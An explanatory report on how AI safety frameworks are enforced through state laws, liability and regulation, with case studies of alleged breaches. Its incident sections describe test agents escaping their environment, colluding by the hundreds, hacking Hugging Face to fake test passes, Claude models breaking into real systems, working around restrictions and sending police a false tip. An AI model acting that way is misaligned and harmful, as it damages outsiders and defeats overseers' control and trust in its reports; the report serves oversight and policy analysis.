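# Holding AI developers to their safety frameworks: liability, regulation and technical enforcement

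## What safety frameworks promise and what it means to enforce them

An AI developer's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that had adopted something similar by early 2026. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, and no regulator was responsible for checking whether companies followed them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since turned parts of them into legal duties. Older law, such as that on negligence and misleading advertising, applies to AI developers as it does to other businesses.

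The frameworks deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Because the frontier changes from month to month, legislators usually set a fixed threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and the EU's main threshold is 10^25. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates from May 2026 that put three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more between the two. Compute is only a proxy for danger, since a small specialised model may do more harm than a large general one.

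### One rule from threshold to release

Most framework rules have an "if-then" form. If a model passes a certain level of capability, then the company must apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes this as the principle behind its original policy. OpenAI's rule on biological weapons, which the company applied to its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, is an example of the whole sequence.

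A safety framework starts with a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and the help must go beyond what that person could get from the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", when it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself carry out the full engineering of a threat without human intervention.

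A company can hardly test for this directly, so OpenAI uses exams in laboratory know-how and sets a pass mark for each in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results of four exams for the High level. On 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, Astra scored 55.78%. The pass mark was 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 41.36%, short of the 54% pass mark. On a third exam, which covered the unwritten knowledge of laboratory work, it scored 63.33% against a pass mark of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. Because a refusal can hide knowledge, OpenAI also calculates an upper bound that counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. Astra also passed the remaining exam, on errors in protocols written by experts. Counting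 the upper bound, Astra exceeded three of the four pass marks. OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and noted that later laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

The High level requires security controls that meet a set standard, and safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets the model. These safeguards can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users do, and limiting access to people the company trusts. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reads both and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. For Astra, OpenAI kept its High safeguards for biology in place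 and released the model on 3 September.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the pass marks, judged the safeguards and made the release decision. Its standard for release is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An outsider trying to enforce such a rule has to show at which step the company departed from it, often with little evidence beyond the company's own reports.

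### From company policy to law

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind soon adopted one too. In May 2024, around the time of an international summit in Seoul, 20 AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to publish such frameworks and follow them.

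California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in the same year. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have imposed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argued for a "trust but verify" approach in which companies disclose more about their safety practices and outsiders get the means to check. Newsom signed a lighter law, S.B. 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois lawmakers approved S.B. 315 in 2026. The Illinois law requires outside evaluation, which legislators in California and New York had included in earlier drafts and then removed.

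The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the largest models (the Act calls a developer a "provider") to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. CSIS found four duties common to all of these regimes: write a framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks, and act to reduce them.

So legislators largely adopted a type of document that the companies had invented, and left the companies to write much of the content. As a result, a company's best-known framework may not be the one with legal force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under the Californian law and as the public summary that the EU code calls for. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices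 that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties.

The two OpenAI documents describe the most dangerous level of hacking ability in nearly the same words, but only the Preparedness Framework pairs that description with a requirement to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The general rule in the legal document is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A company could therefore depart from its better-known policy and still comply with the framework it wrote for the regulator.

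### Four ways for a framework to fail

People often use "broke its safety commitments" for several different things. It is worth keeping them apart, because they call for different legal tools.

The clearest way for a developer to violate its framework is to break an unambiguous rule whose condition has been met. For example, it might class a model as High and then sell access to it with no safeguards against misuse. Where a statute requires a developer to follow its own framework, a regulator who can prove the facts has a strong case.

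Disputes over what a framework means are probably more common. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 text, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the misuse safeguards. Developers have the same trouble with their own frameworks. Anthropic reported that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high, and a large laboratory trial did not settle the question.

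OpenAI's rule on halting development is an example of a commitment that can be read in two ways. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls, and other Astra work continued. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release. The rule's wording does not settle whether OpenAI had to stop all Astra development in August, and OpenAI is the first to interpret it. On one reading it did have to stop, since a company that cannot exclude the danger should act as if the danger were there. On another, the rule applies only after a definite finding and lapses once the company has specified its controls.

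A developer can also weaken a rule before it has to obey it. Anthropic's early policy implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund trace how that changed. The first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The third, of February 2026, dropped the pause commitment but kept the safeguards already in place. Anthropic argued that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals and loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this and prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep, but they also think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks.

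The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers called this a broken commitment. In the terms used here, it was weakened rather than broken, because Anthropic changed the text before the pause fell due. That distinction does little to help anyone who had relied on the promise, and a regulator has little to enforce after such a change unless the law restricts amendments.

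Developers also revise their frameworks routinely. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds, and the company presented the new measures as stricter. Its 2025 framework already allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

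The remaining failure is misstated compliance, where a company falsely describes what it did. This can happen even when the company has followed its framework. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for outside testing only in some cases and only "when available and feasible", so skipping it may be permissible. Telling customers that outsiders had tested the model when they had not would still be a misstatement, and the law on deceptive business practices can apply even where the framework has no legal force.

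### Who answers for what

Suppose a veterinary practice uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions towards a goal, to reorder medicines and print dosage labels. The company that trained the underlying model is the developer. The practice, which put the agent to work, is the deployer. The human operator is the receptionist, who tells the agent to print the day's labels and is supposed to check them. Sometimes one company has all three roles. OpenAI did in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, when models it was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

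Regulation can apply before any harm occurs. For example, a state can penalise a developer for failing to publish a safety framework. Liability makes somebody pay after harm has occurred, although the prospect of paying may encourage care beforehand.

The penalties and remedies that a court or regulator can impose also differ. A civil penalty is money paid to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. Damages go to the injured party. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, so it is the most useful remedy against a continuing danger. A criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a civil claim, and for most serious offences the prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind. Some statutes give injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue over a breach themselves, while others allow only a public official to act.

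Most claims for harm belong to the law of tort, which covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. The usual claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Suppose the agent prints a label with ten times the right dose, and a dog dies. To succeed, the owner must prove four things: that the practice owed a duty of care; that it breached the duty, perhaps by not checking the labels; that the breach caused the death; and that there was damage the law recognises, such as the treatment bills and the value of the dog. A claim against the developer is harder, since the owner would have to identify something the developer should have done differently and show that this would have saved the dog. A safety framework can help as evidence of which dangers the developer foresaw and which precautions it thought reasonable, but departing from the framework does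 not by itself prove negligence.

Under strict liability, the owner would still have to prove causation and damage, but the defendant's care would be no defence. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, so the practice would be liable if its receptionist carelessly approved the label. It is unsettled how far this rule can extend to AI agents, which are not employees.

The table below lists the main tools. In early December 2026, federal licensing and compulsory insurance for frontier developers were still proposals, and technical enforcement was mostly in research and trials.

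| Tool | Who can act | What triggers it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI laws | State authorities, chiefly attorneys general | No published framework, departure from it, false statements, or failure to report a critical safety incident (an event of a kind the law lists) | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of a developer's duties under the Act | Demands for information, model evaluations, limits on sale, fines |
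| Federal proposals | A federal agency or court, if Congress passes them | Lack of a licence, or a finding of grave danger | A block on training or release; possibly preemption, the overriding of state law |
| Government suits | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general | Misleading safety claims; for state suits also public nuisance, conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's safety or rights | Injunctions, payments, civil penalties under some statutes |
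| Hacking laws | Prosecutors, and in some cases victims | Access to a computer without permission, with the required intent | Criminal conviction, damages, injunctions |
| Negligence and product liability | Injured people and businesses | Harm from carelessness or from a defective product | Damages |
| Strict liability and insurance | Injured people; insurers | Harm from an activity or product the rule covers; for insurers, a request for cover | Damages without proof of carelessness; higher premiums or refusal of cover |
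| Compliance reviews (outside checks of whether a developer followed its framework) | Auditors | A legal duty or a contract | Findings that regulators, courts or the public can use; no orders |
| Whistleblowing | Employees, sometimes contractors | Knowledge of a danger or a breach | An investigation; remedies for the employee if the company retaliates |
| Technical checks | Regulators, cloud companies, chip makers | A missing or false attestation, a signed statement of what code or model a machine is running | Refusal of computing power, or evidence for another tool |

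## Cases in which developers are said to have broken their safety commitments

To prove that a company broke its safety framework, an accuser must point to a specific commitment in it, and frameworks contain few of these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older hazardous industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

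The criteria cover four equally weighted subjects. Under risk identification, the researchers looked for ways of finding and modelling dangers, including those nobody has listed yet. Under analysis, they looked for measurable thresholds and a stated limit on how much risk the company will accept. Treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers who decides and who checks. The researchers scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and gave more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider".

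| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
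| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score among the twelve companies is 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of them had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking provisions that at least one competitor already has. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

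The scores measure only what the frameworks say, so a company can score well while ignoring its framework, or badly despite being careful. The ranking also depends on what is counted. Meta comes out just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. A more awkward problem for a regulator is that a low score partly protects a company, since a vague framework is hard to break.

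### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did write down a number. MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt pushes it to lie. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a score of 71.9%.

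xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their commitments, replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater in a model that acts on its own than in one that only chats. That is a reason for having the limit cover coding models. Whether it did cover them depends on the text, and Gallagher mentions no exception. If there was none, this is a plain breach: the company fixed a number, the model exceeded it, and the company released the model anyway. It is the clearest such case on record, although California's law requiring companies to follow their frameworks did not take effect until January 2026, so xAI had broken a voluntary promise and not a statutory duty. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

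xAI had also loosened its rules that summer. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework in August left them out. The company also released Grok 4 without a model card (the document in which developers usually publish test results), despite a commitment to share its evaluations.

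### Disputed readings at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's claim that, at this level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning measures to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated the Californian law.

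OpenAI denied this. It said that the framework requires these safeguards only when High hacking ability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws".

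Critics disputed both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the wording was clear. According to Gallagher, so did the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. On autonomy, the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks without help. OpenAI's safety report also did not support its defence. The company wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", and acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

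The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's position. A company that notices an ambiguity in its own rule can amend the rule before a release, but OpenAI instead explained its preferred reading when it needed it. A regulator would still have to show that the other reading is right, and then deal with a factual dispute about autonomy in which OpenAI holds most of the evidence. This is at most an arguable breach. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and, as Gallagher notes, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

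The complaint against Google depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and a gain of that size appears to qualify. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

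A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, and that for seven days people had used an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show that Google broke its promise to evaluate, because Google says it did evaluate. If the inference is right, Google's first answer was misleading, which is a separate complaint and may be easier to prove.

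### Anthropic's rewritten policy

The accusations against Anthropic concern changes to its written commitments. In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, the company published the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document covering its statutory duties. Gallagher calls it much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and says that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Stelling and colleagues also found the older policy more comprehensive and scored that one instead. Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

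Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, gave as one reason for the change that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If staff decided that a new model had crossed a threshold, the company had to slow down while its competitors carried on, so everybody involved had a motive to decide that it had not. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave TIME a competitive reason, saying that rivals were "blazing ahead".

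If Karnofsky is right, a strict threshold can distort the measurement it depends on, and legal penalties would make this worse unless someone outside the company did the measuring. Gallagher instead concludes from the same facts that the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. Gallagher also doubts that outside audits would help much on their own, since an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied. Neither change breached a rule. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

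### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

The earlier cases were disputes about a text, and nobody had been hurt. In July 2026, a company was hacked before any such dispute began. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and had switched off some safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were looking for a way to beat the test.

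Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company also informed law enforcement. OpenAI later gave a fuller account of the damage in a technical report, stating that the agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four of its private code repositories, and used four accounts on four other online services.

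Accounts of the attack's scale differ, mainly because they count different things. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, describes an attack of roughly two and a half days by "hundreds" of agents. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or about four and a half days. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) gives both durations: over four days on the internet and about two and a half in Hugging Face's system. It mentions only two agents, apparently because there were two models, although one model can run as any number of agents at once.

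Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed count in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. However, OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they wrote, and their remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident.

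Hugging Face had inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fake a pass on tasks that many of them had found impossible. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds.

OpenAI had several warnings. By its own account, an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to a hacking test, which they advised could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. Staff took the system offline and repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of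 these signals.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. California alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that staff traced a connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day, and that the company went public on 21 July. In both accounts, OpenAI found out a week after the attack ended.

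The harm is clear, but it is not clear that OpenAI breached its published framework. Its rule on misuse safeguards, for example, applies before anyone outside the company gets a model, and this was an internal test. California alleges more broadly that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. Internal policies can differ from the framework, so proving all of this may not prove that OpenAI broke the framework.

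The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It alleges that OpenAI and others have since discovered similar attacks by the company's agents, including some on informational websites and on foreign government databases that hold health information. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The suit was pending in early December.

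### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April.

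In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials it then used. In the last, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

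Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped its hacking tests the same day, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. Officials told The Indian Express that both Anthropic and OpenAI had informed the European Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. Whether American law required either company to report depends on how each state defines a critical safety incident.

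Anthropic stressed that its models, unlike OpenAI's, had not broken out of anything. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, the machines had an open internet connection, but Claude had been told that there was none. Claude therefore took the real systems for part of the exercise, and Anthropic thought that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. Claude's mistaken belief explains some of the conduct better than the rest. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real but persuaded itself otherwise. Only the research model stopped once it had concluded that its target was real.

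A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' behaviour, attributing the incidents both to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. By then the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain those actions.

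In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed the incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more. Like the Hugging Face incident, these four cases involved harm to outsiders without a clear breach of a framework. A poorly isolated test and a model's reckless behavior are both safety failures, but neither in itself breaches the Responsible Scaling Policy.

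The next disclosures concerned smaller incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

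On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and that nobody acted on it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false tip is far less serious than the catastrophes that safety frameworks address. California's law, for instance, concerns incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The White House nonetheless described Claude's conduct as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, and officials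 said that AI companies must now notify the parties affected by such incidents.

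## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (S.B. 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, turned safety frameworks from company policies into a legal obligation. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same basic template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so most of what follows about the Californian law applies in all three states.

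### What S.B. 53 requires

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later rounds of training on the same model count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill set that figure at $100 million, and legislators raised it to meet objections.

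Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up with a very large model and little revenue could ignore these duties without facing one.

A large developer must also write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company, such as a model getting around human oversight. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services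 a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

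A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has followed its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so an honest but careless claim is still a violation.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The penalty section does not provide for an injunction, so the attorney general cannot use it to stop a release, but other laws remain available. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident, it asked for an injunction as well as penalties.

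### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law than the original version was, but still markedly different in places. Illinois's governor, J.B. Pritzker, signed S.B. 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), three days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. The table draws on the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

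| | California (S.B. 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (S.B. 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours from having facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
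| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years; $1,000 a day for failing to file | Disclosure statement every year; $1,000 a day for failing to file |
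| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The laws have the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines and also leave less room to delay when those deadlines start. California's deadline runs from when a developer "discovers" an incident, and a company could argue that it had not discovered one until its lawyers finished determining what happened. In the other two states, the deadline runs from when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

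A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact details, and the new office does not examine the model before the company goes ahead, so the rule is closer to registration than to licensing.

That office does have the power to write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, which no Californian agency received. An earlier draft of S.B. 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the Act covers. Legislators replaced this with a yearly report to the legislature in which the state's Department of Technology recommends changes.

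### GPT-5.3-Codex as a test case

The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates how a case under S.B. 53 might run. The Midas Project says the model's High rating for hacking triggered a requirement for misalignment safeguards, but OpenAI says the requirement applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

The attorney general would first show that the Act applies. OpenAI is far above the revenue threshold, and it released the model in February 2026, a month after the Act took effect. If OpenAI did not concede that the model exceeded 10^26 operations, proving it might require the company's records. The attorney general would also have to identify the framework in force at release. The Midas Project relied on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's separate document for regulators dates only from May, so the company could not use it to defend the February release.

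The attorney general would also have to prove that OpenAI breached its framework. If the Midas Project has read the framework correctly, the state could rely on OpenAI's own High rating and would only need to show that the safeguards were missing. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the state would also have to prove the model's autonomy. It would need to use the results of OpenAI's substitute tests and persuade a court that the company's own experts had misjudged them.

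S.B. 53 contains no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, and by analogy they should read unclear wording in OpenAI's framework against OpenAI. But a framework is not a contract with the state, and courts are reluctant to penalise anybody for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear at the time. That reluctance makes less sense when the defendant wrote the rule and could have clarified it before the release. Still, the ambiguity means either side could win an argument over what should be a simple question of fact.

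Good faith would not be a complete defence. The Act's good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its framework has still failed to comply. Its honesty might reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

The attorney general could also claim that OpenAI made a misleading statement, because it announced safeguards in the introduction to its safety report and conceded only on page 29 that they might appear to fall short. But disclosing the problem in the same document is decent evidence of good faith, so this claim looks weaker than the one about the framework.

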